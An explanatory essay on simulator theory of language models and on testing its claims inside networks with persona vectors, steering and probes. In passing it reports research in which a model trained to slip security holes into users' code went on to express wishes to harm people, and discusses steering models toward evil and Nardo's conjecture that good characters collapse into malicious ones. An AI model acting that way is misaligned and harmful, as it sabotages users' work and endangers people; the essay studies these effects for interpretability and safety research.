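# Simulator theory and the claims not yet measured in language model activations

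## What does simulator theory say about language models?

Simulator theory describes a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, as a general rule for continuing any text. On this account, the rule produces the characters who seem to speak through the model, including the polite assistant that most people meet, roughly as a weather simulation produces storms without being a storm. The pseudonymous writer Janus set out the theory in September 2022 in the essay "Simulators". Researchers at the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic have since published their own versions.

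Some of the theory's claims are visible in the text a model produces. Others seem to be about the inside of the model, and those were hard to test in 2022. Researchers can now find directions in a network's activations that track a character's traits, and can change the model's behaviour by shifting the activations along those directions. But a trait such as flattery is much simpler to look for than many possible characters, or a simulator separate from all of them.

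### How a language model writes

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where wₙ₊₁ is the next token and w₁ … wₙ are the tokens so far. Those earlier tokens are the context, or the prompt if a user typed them. During training, the model processes an enormous amount of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts it to give more probability to the token that actually comes next.

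To turn the network's probabilities into text, a program draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the network again on the longer context. It repeats these steps for each new token.

Suppose a language model is given the context *The border guard looked up from the passport and said, "*. It might assign a probability of 20 per cent to "Welcome" and 15 per cent to "This", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens (the figures are invented). If the program draws "Welcome", the text could continue, "Welcome home. Your mother has been asking after you." If it draws "This", the guard might say, "This is not your photograph." On a third run, he might hint at a bribe. The same network can produce a family friend, a suspicious official or a corrupt one, because the context doesn't determine which of them is speaking.

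A base model is a network that has had only this training in prediction. If someone asks it a question, it may answer, or it may add four more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers turn a base model into a chatbot. Developers format the context as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and have the model continue the Assistant's lines. One early version, from 2021, placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's question. Developers now add post-training, which adjusts the network to make helpful and accurate replies more probable and harmful ones less so. The Assistant becomes the default speaker, though the model still samples its lines token by token.

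### What happens inside the network

The network's parameters are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one text to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes anew for each text.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with thousands of entries in a large model. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Layers can also bring in information from earlier positions in the text, which is how the word "passport" can affect what the guard says a few words later. Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

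The residual stream is a sensible place to look for a record of who is speaking, because every layer reads from it and adds to it. Researchers can compare its values across texts, or change them during a run (called steering) and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Apart from small rounding effects, the same context always gives the same activations and probabilities. Randomness enters only when the program draws a token. The three border guards therefore share a single set of activations up to the quotation mark. Simulator theory appears to include a claim about whether those activations contain three guards in some sense, one vague guard, or only statistics about what people say at borders.

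### From a physics analogy to the persona selection model

When Janus wrote "Simulators", most writing on the risks of advanced AI assumed that a powerful system would be an agent, something that acts to achieve a goal. OpenAI's GPT-3, which Janus had used for many hours, did not fit this description. It could continue a text as a schemer, as the schemer's victim, or as a table of dates, with no apparent tendency toward any of them.

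Janus answered with an analogy to physics. The same laws of physics govern a student who does badly in an exam and another who passes, so we attribute the bad mark to the student rather than to the laws. The language model corresponds to the laws, and Janus calls it the simulator. The student corresponds to a simulacrum (plural simulacra), an entity that appears in the generated text. A mistake by one simulacrum is therefore weak evidence about what the simulator could produce from a different prompt. Janus also recognized that the analogy is loose here, because a trained network stores a great deal of knowledge in its parameters, whereas physical law contains no course material.

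The essay was mostly about base models. In May 2023, Shanahan and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots, hoping to give people a way to talk about a chatbot's "beliefs" without taking the word literally. In their simpler picture, the chatbot plays a single role, as an actor does. They think this suggests too much preparation, since an actor has studied the part and a chatbot's character isn't fixed in advance. In their second picture, which is closer to improvised theatre, the chatbot maintains a "superposition of simulacra", a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new line narrows it.

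Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, gives up, and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all of its answers. If the person regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits, which a player who had settled on an object at the start could not do. Shanahan and colleagues propose a vocabulary for describing behaviour and take no position on whether a chatbot explicitly represents simulacra at all, which matters a good deal for anyone who wants to measure simulacra.

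A more mathematical version had appeared two months earlier, on 3 March 2023, from Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-Post)*. It starts from a large collection of processes that could have produced text on the internet, real ones and imaginary ones alike; the example is a chess game between Magnus Carlsen and Queen Elizabeth II. The model begins with a weight on each process and revises the weights as it reads, roughly by Bayes' rule, so that a process gains weight if it made the observed text likely. The prediction for the next token is then a weighted average:

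P(next token | text) = Σₛ P(s | text) × Pₛ(next token | text)

Here *s* runs over the processes, P(s | text) is the current weight of process *s*, and Pₛ is the prediction that *s* would make by itself. Nardo later corrected one detail by assigning the weights to whole scenes, such as the chess game, and defining a simulacrum as one participant in a scene. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, like the work of Shanahan and colleagues, lets readers treat the existence of simulacra as fact or as a loose way of talking.

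The fullest recent version of simulator theory is the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah published on Anthropic's alignment blog in February 2026. They "claim no originality" for the core idea and list Janus and Shanahan among their predecessors. They mainly add an account of post-training. During pre-training, a language model learns to simulate many personas, which are characters with recognisable traits, drawn from real people, fiction and earlier AI systems. Post-training then works like evidence about one of these personas, the Assistant. Each training example gives more weight to versions of the Assistant who would have given that reply and less to the others. Post-training still leaves a range of possible Assistants, which the conversation narrows further. On this account, one can predict a chatbot's behaviour by asking what the Assistant would do.

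The idea explains some odd experimental results. In 2025 work that Marks and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to slip security holes into code that users had asked for in good faith. The model then expressed wishes to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. According to the persona selection model, the training examples suggested that the Assistant was malicious, or perhaps sarcastic, and such a character would misbehave elsewhere too. When users in the training examples openly asked for insecure code, the same replies no longer suggested malice, and the broad misbehaviour did not appear. The explanation fits these results, but it came after them, so it counts for less than a successful prediction would.

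Marks and colleagues consider it an open question whether the Assistant accounts for everything a chatbot does, or whether the underlying network could have some agency of its own.

These authors use "simulator" in different ways. Janus means the trained model, considered as a rule. Shanahan and colleagues also include the program that draws the tokens, and even the user interface. Nardo distinguishes "Static GPT", the network that turns a context into probabilities, from "Dynamic GPT", the running process that keeps adding tokens. The difference matters in practice because activations belong to the network, while the conversation a user sees comes from the running process. Below, "simulator" has Janus's meaning.

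### Four claims

Four claims recur in this literature and go beyond the observation that a model can write in many voices:

1. A language model represents several possible characters at once, each with its own weight.
2. The simulator is distinct from the characters that it simulates, and their goals and beliefs are not its own.
3. A well-behaved character tends to collapse into its opposite as the text goes on, and seldom changes back.
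4. A character exists only across the continuations that one could sample from the model, and no single step of the computation contains it.

The claim about weights is clearest in Nardo's formula, and the separation of simulator from simulacra is the main idea of Janus's essay. Shanahan and colleagues are especially firm on this separation, holding that the simulator has no agency, "not even in a degraded sense". The claim about collapse comes from Nardo, who presents the tendency as a conjecture and calls the opposite character a "waluigi", after Luigi's rival in Nintendo's games. The last claim is a sharper version of a remark by Shanahan and colleagues that simulacra come into being only when the simulator runs.

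Someone could accept some of these claims without accepting the others. They might agree that a model assigns weights to many characters but see no reason why the nasty ones should come to dominate. The persona selection model, for instance, relies on a distribution over personas, leaves open whether the simulator is independent, and does not depend on collapse.

### Why matching the text is not enough

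Each of these claims can be true of a model's text while the network does something quite different from what the words suggest. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* (Nardo, 2023), published later in March 2023, gives an example using the prompt "Alice tosses a coin 100 times and the results were". Suppose that about 90% of the model's continuations look like fair tosses, and the rest are split equally between all heads and all tails.

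In simulator theory, the natural description of this is that the model is simulating three coins, a fair one with a weight of 0.9 and two trick coins with a weight of 0.05 each. This description also gives the right probabilities. After ten heads in a row, Bayes' rule puts about 98 per cent of the weight on the coin that always lands heads, and the probability of an eleventh head is about 99 per cent.

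Other descriptions fit equally well. The model can be described as simulating a single coin that is usually fair but sometimes gets stuck. It can also be described as simulating 2¹⁰⁰ scripts, each listing one fixed sequence of results, with every toss ruling out the scripts that disagree with it. Both descriptions give an eleventh head the same 99 per cent probability. They assign every possible sequence the same probability as the three-coin description does, so no amount of sampled text could favour one of the three descriptions.

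Two networks could differ in the same way. One might carry a value in its residual stream that tracks how likely the trick coin is, and use that value whenever the coin comes up. The other might count the heads at the start of the list and convert the count into a probability by a learned rule, without representing a coin at all. Both would write identical text, so telling them apart would require examining their activations and testing what happens when those activations are changed. The same difficulty arises when the simulated thing is a border guard or a helpful assistant instead of a coin.

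Nardo calls this the preferred decomposition problem and concedes that without a solution simulator theory is "either ill-defined, trivial, or arbitrary". One possible solution is a pragmatic reading, on which a model writing a dialogue between Julius Caesar and Cicero can be said to contain a Caesar so long as historians of the late Roman Republic are the best people to predict what comes next. The theory then amounts to advice about which experts to consult. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* accepts this advice but rejects the pragmatic reading as an account of what the theory means. Nardo expected some objective structure in trained models to single out one decomposition, as physicists hope will happen for quantum states, but left the argument for a later article.

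## What counts as finding a character in the activations?

To show that a network tracks a trick coin, a researcher would have to find a quantity in its activations that follows the coin and that the network uses. For characters, researchers have come closest with single traits, such as malice or flattery. Much of this work follows a method from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi, Sleight and colleagues, 2025).

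A persona vector is a direction in the residual stream whose strength rises and falls with one trait. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found seven persona vectors in two small open chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The main experiments covered evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), and supplementary experiments covered optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour.

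### From two prompts to a direction

The researchers start with a description of the trait in ordinary English and turn it into pairs of opposite instructions, such as to be evil or to be harmless. They then put the same questions to the model under both instructions. A typical question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. The model may advise keeping the money when told to be evil, and will probably advise returning the wallet when told to be harmless.

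*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. Early snapshots are base models and don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a man called Alex, either as someone out to cause harm or as someone devoted to human wellbeing, and had the model continue a sentence about Alex finding the wallet. Twenty situations and five wordings of the description gave 100 prompts for each trait. A second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each continuation from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. The researchers kept only continuations that scored above 50 on both, because a reply that ignores the description provides no evidence about the trait.

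They then averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each continuation, at one chosen layer. Averaging again over all the evil continuations gives one vector, h̄⁺, and averaging over all the harmless ones gives another, h̄⁻. The persona vector is the difference:

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

The subtraction removes whatever the two groups share, such as being in English or being about a wallet. Ideally, only the trait is left.

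If activations had three entries instead of thousands, and averaged (2, 5, 1) for evil replies and (2, 1, 2) for harmless ones, the persona vector would be the difference, (0, 4, −1). To measure the trait in a new reply, a researcher multiplies the reply's activations by the vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get the projection. A reply with activations (1, 4, 1) scores 15, and one with (3, 1, 2) scores 2. The first entry has no effect because the two groups had the same average there.

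To steer the model, a program adds a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model is running:

h ← h + αv

Adding half the vector to (3, 1, 2) gives (3, 3, 1.5), which raises the score from 2 to 10.5. A negative α lowers the score. Chen and colleagues brought out a trait by adding its vector and suppressed it by subtracting the vector. They also used the vectors to predict and control personality changes after narrow training, like the malice that a model trained on insecure code shows on other subjects.

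### Four tests

This case suggests four tests for any claim that a network contains an internal counterpart of a character, or of part of one:

1. Researchers can read the quantity from the activations.
2. The reading predicts what the model does on texts that played no part in finding it.
3. Changing the quantity changes behaviour in the way the claim predicts.
4. The results beat simple controls, such as a random direction or a count of telltale words.

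The trick coin shows how something other than a trait could pass. Suppose a researcher finds a value in the residual stream that seems to track how much weight the model gives to the coin that always lands heads. The value should climb as heads pile up in lists the researcher hasn't used before. If she sets it to zero after ten heads, the model's probability of an eleventh should fall from 99 per cent to about 50, even though the text hasn't changed. Altering a random direction by the same amount should not have this effect.

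### Why a reading alone is weak evidence

The subtraction always produces a vector, whether or not the network represents anything of interest. With 200 replies and several thousand dimensions, some direction will almost always separate the replies perfectly into two groups, even if the researcher formed the groups by tossing a coin. So if a direction separates the examples it was computed from, that doesn't show that the network represents a character.

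Even if the direction also separates new examples, it may be tracking something that only tends to accompany the trait. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B and used it to steer the model in the Dictator Game, where one player receives $100 and decides how much to give another. When they steered toward altruism, the word "kind" appeared about once per reply, compared with once in fifty replies without steering. When they steered away from it, "utility" appeared 1.5 times per reply instead of 0.2. A program that only counted words could probably sort these replies quite well.

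Researchers can check for this directly. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares a classifier that reads activations with one that uses only word statistics, which weight a word by how often it occurs in a text and how rare it is elsewhere. The word-based classifier did significantly worse on new datasets. Both classifiers were detecting high-stakes conversations, but the same comparison would work for traits. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) instead rewords the text. Across 500 pairs of contrasting texts, the difference in how often an internal feature for conscientiousness was active was 316 with the original wording and 329 after paraphrasing, so the feature wasn't merely picking up particular phrases.

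A reading can also be accurate but give little control. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then fitted directions in the model's activations to the characters' scores on five broad traits, such as extraversion. The directions cleanly separated adjectives that psychologists associate with the high and low ends of each trait, even though the fitting had not used those adjectives. Steering along the extraversion direction also changed which statements the model picked from a fixed list to describe itself. But steering had limited influence on open-ended writing, and further context in the prompt could easily override it.

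*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the two groups of activations are and how well steering works. How clearly a trait shows up in the activations is therefore a poor guide to whether steering can change it.

### How persona vectors do on the other tests

Sun and Zhang's work is a fair test of prediction because they built the vector from 50 moral dilemmas, about things like charity and helping co-workers, and tested it on a different kind of text. They measured the projection of the model's activations onto the vector while the model played six economic games. Prompts that encouraged altruism raised both the projection and the judge's rating of how altruistic the reply was. Prompts that encouraged selfishness barely changed either one compared with having no such prompt. The model may have been selfish by default,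 or selfishness may lie along a different direction rather than directly opposite altruism.

But they averaged the projection over the finished reply. Those activations reflect words the model has already written, so a high reading may only confirm what a reader could see in the text. It would be better to measure at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any of the reply.

The evidence from steering is stronger. In the Dictator Game, the model gave away $15 on average without steering and as much as $55 with it. In *PERSONA* (2026), trait scores rose steadily as the researchers added more of each vector, as one would expect if the direction represents the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues raised OLMo-3-7B's average evil score from about 1.5 to between 9 and 23 out of 100, depending on whether the model was continuing a description, a dialogue or a story. The scores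 varied widely, so some replies probably became very malicious while many hardly changed.

Sun and Zhang also found that a judge's ratings may not match the model's behaviour. When they steered the model toward forgiveness in a game of trust, the judge rated its replies as more forgiving, but the model gave less money to the player who had betrayed it. It wrote about cautiously "rebuilding confidence" and settled on small sums, around $30. Checking judges against people doesn't remove this worry. People agreed with GPT-4.1-mini 91 per cent of the time in Moskvoretskii and colleagues' study, but they were comparing pairs of replies that it had scored far apart, one below 20 and the other above 70.

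Controls matter because a large push in almost any direction can disturb a network. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports steering with 50 random directions at each of three layers. Between 40 and 72 per cent of them, depending on the layer, had effects consistent enough to pass the study's filter. Most of these effects were hard to classify, and none of the random directions brought out the Assistant, though some of the directions the researchers had found in the model did. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the rate of story events labelled "social" by 6.6 percentage points. The direction under study still had a larger effect, by 23.7 points when the researchers pushed the rate up and by 17.8 when they pushed it down. Without the random direction, the researchers could not have told how much of the effect came from disturbing the network.

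Moskvoretskii and colleagues used two controls for persona vectors, each applied at the same layer and strength as the real vector. The first was a random direction. For the second, they randomly reassigned the "evil" and "harmless" labels on the replies used to build the persona vector, then repeated the subtraction. The second control is especially useful because it keeps the same text and arithmetic and removes only the link to the trait. Across four traits and five training snapshots, the real vectors had three to ten times the effect of the controls. For sycophancy, the real vector raised the score by up to 42.5 points, while the controls mostly lowered it.

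So persona vectors pass all four tests reasonably well, at least for some traits. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested how far the method extends, using 53 traits in two open models. They called a trait steerable if it scored below 70 out of 100 before steering and rose by at least 10 points with it, and natural if it started at 70 or more and rose by no more than 10. They called a trait intractable if it started low and stayed low, or if the method gave no usable vector for it.

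| Model | Steerable | Natural | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 24 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 29 | 6 |

The natural traits include empathy, trustworthiness and all nine task-related traits, such as resourcefulness. They make up much of the Assistant's ordinary character, and they are hard to test by adding a steering vector because their scores are already near the top of the scale. Subtracting the vector instead tends to work less well. In Sun and Zhang's games, steering strongly against altruism even made the model more generous. We therefore learn most from steering about traits that the default character doesn't have.

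### A handle on a trait

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues against treating a vector that passes these tests as the model's representation of evil. In experiments with two models and five traits, many vectors pointing in different directions had the same effect on behaviour. The vectors steered reliably, but their effect alone could not show which of them, if any, corresponded to the concept.

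Moskvoretskii and colleagues found something similar when they extracted a vector for evil from each of three formats, which were descriptions of Alex, dialogues and short stories. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Every pair scored below 0.5, but a vector from any one format could steer text in the others. Random vectors in a space this large are nearly always close to right angles, so the three are clearly related. They also produced somewhat different kinds of evil. The dialogue vector, for example, produced more harm in the name of a moral cause and very little sadism. The network may represent "evil" as a loose group of related traits, with the choice of prompts narrowing down which ones a vector captures.

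### What the method tends to find

The same study offers some support for the persona selection model's account of post-training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted working vectors after only 0.22 per cent of OLMo-3's pre-training. These early vectors could still steer the finished chat model, though their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pre-training was only about 0.3. So post-training didn't have to create these traits from nothing.

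It is harder to judge how much of the Assistant has this origin. Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from pre-training may be systematically easier to interpret than those that post-training builds from scratch. If so, researchers will mostly find carried-over features, whatever share of the network they make up, and the persona selection model will look better supported than it is. They call this a streetlight effect.

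The persona vector method seems especially prone to this bias. It starts from a trait that someone can describe in words, and it needs a model that can write convincing examples of the trait and its opposite. We would expect a network to learn such traits from human writing. If post-training had produced a disposition with no familiar name, nobody would have thought to write prompts for it.

A failed search is weak evidence that a trait is absent, because the method can miss familiar traits too. When Zeng and colleagues looked for an evil vector in gpt-oss-20b, the model refused to write the evil examples, so they had nothing to subtract. They then took an evil vector from a fine-tuned version, and it worked in the original model.

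### From a trait to a character

A character in simulator theory has many traits at once, belongs to someone in the text, and can last from one line to the next, so a level of malice alone does not describe one. One could describe a character by its readings on many persona vectors. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a persona is a region in the space of such readings, where a model tends to settle. They leave open whether these regions have real boundaries or blend gradually into one another.

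You also can't tell from a persona vector alone whose trait it represents. Moskvoretskii and colleagues derived their vectors from third-person sentences about Alex, and the same vectors made a chat model more malicious when it spoke as itself. The direction seems to represent the trait in a story character as well as in the speaker. Sun and Zhang made a separate vector for the model's expectation that *other* players would be altruistic. It had a larger effect than the original altruism vector on the model's predictions of what others would give, so the two are at least partly distinct. Anyone looking for a particular character would need to know whether their vector represents the speaker's trait, someone else's, or both.

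Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on the same question using the Assistant Axis, a direction that tracks how far a model is from its default role. They chose a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B drifts into claiming to be conscious. They kept the model's position on the axis near the default while it wrote its replies, but did not intervene while it processed the user's messages. Its position during the user's messages was almost the same as in a run with no intervention. They infer that the model uses this direction to represent the user during the user's turns, and that the Assistant's persona is active only while the model is writing.

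If so, something must bring the persona back for the next reply. The text might do it, but a model also stores intermediate results for every past token and uses them to process later ones. In a second experiment, Beckmann and Butlin edited these stored values at the Assistant's past tokens without changing the conversation's text. They then asked the model ten times who it was. It always called itself a "ghost in the machine" without the edit and a language model with it. This suggests that a persona persists partly through the stored activations. Both results are preliminary and come from one model.

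Even a reading that lasted through the whole conversation and clearly belonged to one speaker would not show how many characters the model was representing. Suppose that a hostility vector reads 10 for a plainly hostile border guard and 0 for a friendly one, and that it reads 5 just before the guard in the earlier example speaks. That reading could come from one rather cool guard. It could equally come from a hostile guard and a friendly one, each with a weight of one half, because the projection of an average is the average of the projections: ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. Many sampled continuations would give mostly lukewarm greetings in the first case and a mix of warm welcomes and threats in the second.

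## What does it mean for a model to be many characters at once?

The hostility reading of 5 could come from one cool border guard or from two possible guards with equal weights. Simulator theorists prefer the second description, but they have worded it in stronger and weaker ways. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan suggests that we can view a chatbot as role-playing many possible characters "all at once". In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), he writes of a model "maintaining a distribution over possible characters". The first wording sounds more like a claim about what happens inside the network, while a distribution might only summarise what the model would write if we sampled it many times.

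### Two other meanings of "superposition"

Researchers who study the insides of networks use "superposition" to mean storing many more features than a network has dimensions. A space with three dimensions has room for only three directions at right angles to one another, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles. A network can use these directions to store features, with a little interference between them. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) describes superposition as a central idea of the field.

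Features stored this way can be present together, since a sentence can be sarcastic, in French and about a border. But the characters in a superposition of simulacra are alternatives whose weights add up to 1, so evidence for the friendly guard reduces the weight on the others. A network could pack features tightly without assigning weights to characters.

The word "superposition" comes from quantum mechanics, and Janus emphasized the connection. The essay "Language models are multiverse generators" compares a model to the laws of a quantum multiverse, in which every possible outcome happens on some branch. *Link to Language models are multiverse generators*, a post recommending the essay, calls this a "playful metaphysical frame". Shanahan and colleagues likewise describe the possible next tokens as existing in a superposition that collapses when one is drawn. But drawing a token rarely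 settles who is speaking. If the guard's first word is "Good", he could still be friendly or hostile.

The mathematics doesn't carry over from physics either. Quantum amplitudes can be negative or complex numbers, so two routes to the same outcome can cancel each other. Nardo calls the weights on a language model's characters "amplitudes", but they are ordinary probabilities, so each character can only add to the probability of a word.

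### Ada and Ben

Suppose that a model is continuing an interview, and that the person answering is either Ada or Ben. Ada answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and Ben with probability 0.1, whatever the question. Nothing in the text so far favours either of them, so each has a weight of ½. Nardo's formula then gives the probability of a "yes" as a weighted average:

P(yes) = ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5

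If the answer is "yes", Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the character gave to that answer, then divides by the total so that the weights still add up to 1:

Ada's new weight = (½ × 0.9) / 0.5 = 0.9

Ben's weight falls to 0.1, and the probability that the next answer is also "yes" becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

By contrast, a single person halfway between Ada and Ben would say "yes" half the time, regardless of what came before.

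| Answers so far | Ada's weight | Next "yes", Ada or Ben | Next "yes", halfway person |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| yes | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| yes, yes | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| yes, no | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Distinguishing the two cases takes more than one answer. Two yeses in a row have a probability of 0.41 if the speaker is either Ada or Ben, and 0.25 if the speaker is the halfway person.

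The formula averages probabilities. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* had described the model as averaging logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities in its last step, which gives different results. Suppose a friendly guard opens with "Welcome" 90 per cent of the time, "Next" 9 per cent and "This" 1 per cent, while a hostile guard swaps the figures for "Welcome" and "This". With equal weights, averaging the probabilities leaves "Next" at 9 per cent. Averaging the logits raises it to 32 per cent, because this method lowers the probability of words that either guard would rarely say. The result resembles a compromise between the guards more than a mixture of two possible guards.

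Nardo uses the mixture to explain why extravagant praise in a prompt may backfire. Truthful writers don't describe anyone as having an IQ of 9000, so a prompt that describes Jane that way should lead the model to put more weight on a Jane from bad fiction, who is said to be brilliant but makes silly mistakes. More modest praise should leave more weight on a character who really is clever. Nardo gives no measurements for this example.

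### One person can do the same

Now imagine Carla, who starts out undecided and is swayed by her own answers. She keeps a running score, *d*, which is the number of times she has said "yes" minus the number of times she has said "no". She then says "yes" with probability

0.1 + 0.8 × 9ᵈ / (9ᵈ + 1)

At the start, *d* is 0 and the probability is 0.5. The probability is exactly 0.82 after one "yes" and 0.89 after two. Carla matches the mixture of Ada and Ben after every possible sequence of answers, because the fraction in her rule is Ada's weight, calculated from the score. So no number of interviews could show whether the model was uncertain between two people whose chances of saying "yes" stay fixed, or was writing one person whose chance changes with her earlier answers.

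The same applies to the game of twenty questions. Getting a different object on a second try doesn't show that there are many players, each with an object in mind. A single player who makes up the answers and invents an object only when forced to would behave the same way.

Any mixture of characters can also be described as a single character who chooses each word with the probability the mixture assigns it after the text so far. Such a character may be strange, but people in real text also react to what they have already said, so we can't exclude Carla just because she has a memory.

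### Many casts for the same text

We can also replace Ada and Ben with a larger cast. Suppose the speaker is someone who always says "yes" (weight 0.32), someone who always says "no" (0.32), or someone who tosses a fair coin for each answer (0.36). This trio gives every sequence of up to three answers the same probability as Ada and Ben do, but the two casts differ from the fourth answer onward. After three yeses, the probability of another "yes" is 0.90 with Ada and Ben and 0.94 with the trio.

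So text can sometimes rule out a particular cast, provided we say in advance how its members behave. If every member must ignore earlier answers, a theorem of Bruno de Finetti's from the 1930s implies that only one cast fits the probabilities of all possible sequences. If we allow characters who remember earlier answers, Carla fits too, and so do countless others. The number of characters in the text therefore depends on how much we let one character change.

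This is the problem behind Nardo's three descriptions of a tossed coin. Nardo has also called it the preferred basis problem, after the question in quantum mechanics of which way of splitting up a state describes the world we see. Like the coin, any model can be described as a single process, which is the model itself, or as a separate process for every possible text.

*Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* plans to solve the problem partly by using the fact that the weights stay the same on average, apart from small effects when old text drops out of the context. Ada's weight starts at 0.5 and is equally likely to go to 0.9 or 0.1, so its average is still 0.5. From 0.9, it rises to about 0.99 with probability 0.82 or falls to 0.5 with probability 0.18, which averages 0.9. But this property holds for every exact mixture, including the trio and, trivially, Carla alone, whose weight is always 1.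 It therefore isn't enough to identify the right cast without some further condition.

### A way of describing the output

In its weakest sense, "many characters at once" is just a mathematical redescription of the model's output, and Shanahan and colleagues' argument requires only that sense.

No experiment could refute this reading, because every model's output is a mixture of some kind, even the gibberish of an untrained network. We can still ask whether the description is useful, and whether a particular set of characters, chosen beforehand, predicts the text better than a simpler account would. Nardo clearly intends a stronger claim, and expects that a trained network could be described in terms of characters but one with random parameters could not. That must be a claim about the structure of trained networks, or at least about some property that not every distribution has.

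### Weights in the activations

A stronger reading is that the network computes the weights and stores them in its activations. Yan and colleagues give a precise version of this for "tasks", which can be much simpler than characters. In one set-up, a program chooses a biased die from a fixed collection, rolls it many times and records the results. A small transformer, the type of network used in large language models, learns to predict the next roll. Its input doesn't identify the die, so the network has to infer it from the earlier rolls.

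Their proposal is that at some layer the residual stream has approximately this form:

h ≈ μ + Σₖ βₖθₖ + ν

Here μ is the average state at that position in the sequence, and ν depends on the latest roll. The vector θₖ is the average state after a long run of rolls from die *k*, minus the average over all the dice. The weights βₖ are never negative and add up to 1, so the state lies somewhere among the points for the individual dice. The further claim is that each βₖ is approximately the probability, by Bayes' rule, that the rolls came from die *k*.

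If a network treated Ada and Ben this way, its state would start halfway between Ada's point and Ben's. After one "yes", it would be nine-tenths of the way from Ben's point to Ada's.

Yan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a network in such a state needs only two more transformer blocks to produce the right mixture. It can look up what each die would do next and average the results using the weights. Some further computation seems necessary, because averaging the vectors just before the last step would more or less average the logits and produce the guards' compromise greeting. The theorem doesn't show that training leads to such a network, though Yan and colleagues report that their small networks did learn states like these.

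Confirming this reading for characters would require decoding the right weights from the activations with a simple decoder, such as a projection onto a direction. The weights depend only on the text, and the activations contain a great deal of information about the text, so a powerful enough decoder could compute the weights by applying Bayes' rule even if the network never did. As with the trick coin, changing the stored weight also has to change the output. If a researcher moves Ada's weight from 0.9 back to 0.5 after a "yes", the probability of another "yes" should fall from 0.82 to 0.5.

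Carla's running score would pass that test as well, since Ada's weight is a function of it. The two are easier to tell apart if Ada and Ben also differ in other ways. For example, Ada might be a chemist who writes long sentences, and Ben a sailor who swears. Changing a real weight on Ada should then affect the vocabulary, the sentence length and the chemistry together, each by the amount that the difference between the two people predicts. If changing the quantity affects only yes-or-no answers, the network has probably learned a rule about those answers, which would count against a stored weight on Ada. If it affects everything as predicted, someone could still argue that there is one changeable person who becomes more like a chemist whenever she says "yes", but the disagreement would be mostly about wording.

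A model might also continue a character's lines without having stored any characters in training. Yan and colleagues distinguish retrieving a task seen in training from learning a new one using statistics of the context, such as how often each number has appeared. Suppose the interview contains hundreds of answers from a stranger who says "yes" 70 per cent of the time. A model that could only weigh Ada against Ben would put nearly all its probability on Ada and predict "yes" with probability 0.9, while a model that counted the answers would predict 0.7. So a model that imitates an unfamiliar voice well may just be using patterns in the context.

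The dice are also easier than people because, once you know the die, earlier rolls tell you nothing more about the next one. The framework still works if the next token depends on a fixed number of recent tokens, but Yan and colleagues found that it failed for sequences with hidden brackets that had to balance, where an opening bracket may need closing much later. Characters in stories often seem more like the brackets. Someone who makes a promise in the first chapter may have to keep it in the last, and knowing what sort of person he is won't tell you what he promised.

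A failed search would again be only weak evidence that the weights are absent, because a network could store them in a form other than a simple average of vectors. Researchers would have stronger evidence if they found what the network used instead, such as the running score, and showed that it accounted for the predictions without any weights on characters.

### Separate simulations

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* suggests something stronger still when it states that the model "is simulating every process consistent with the prompt". Read literally, this means that before the guard speaks, the network is already working out what each possible guard is doing. Stored weights don't require that. In the construction from Yan and colleagues, the network only looks up each die's next-roll probabilities, as if from a table, without simulating any rolls.

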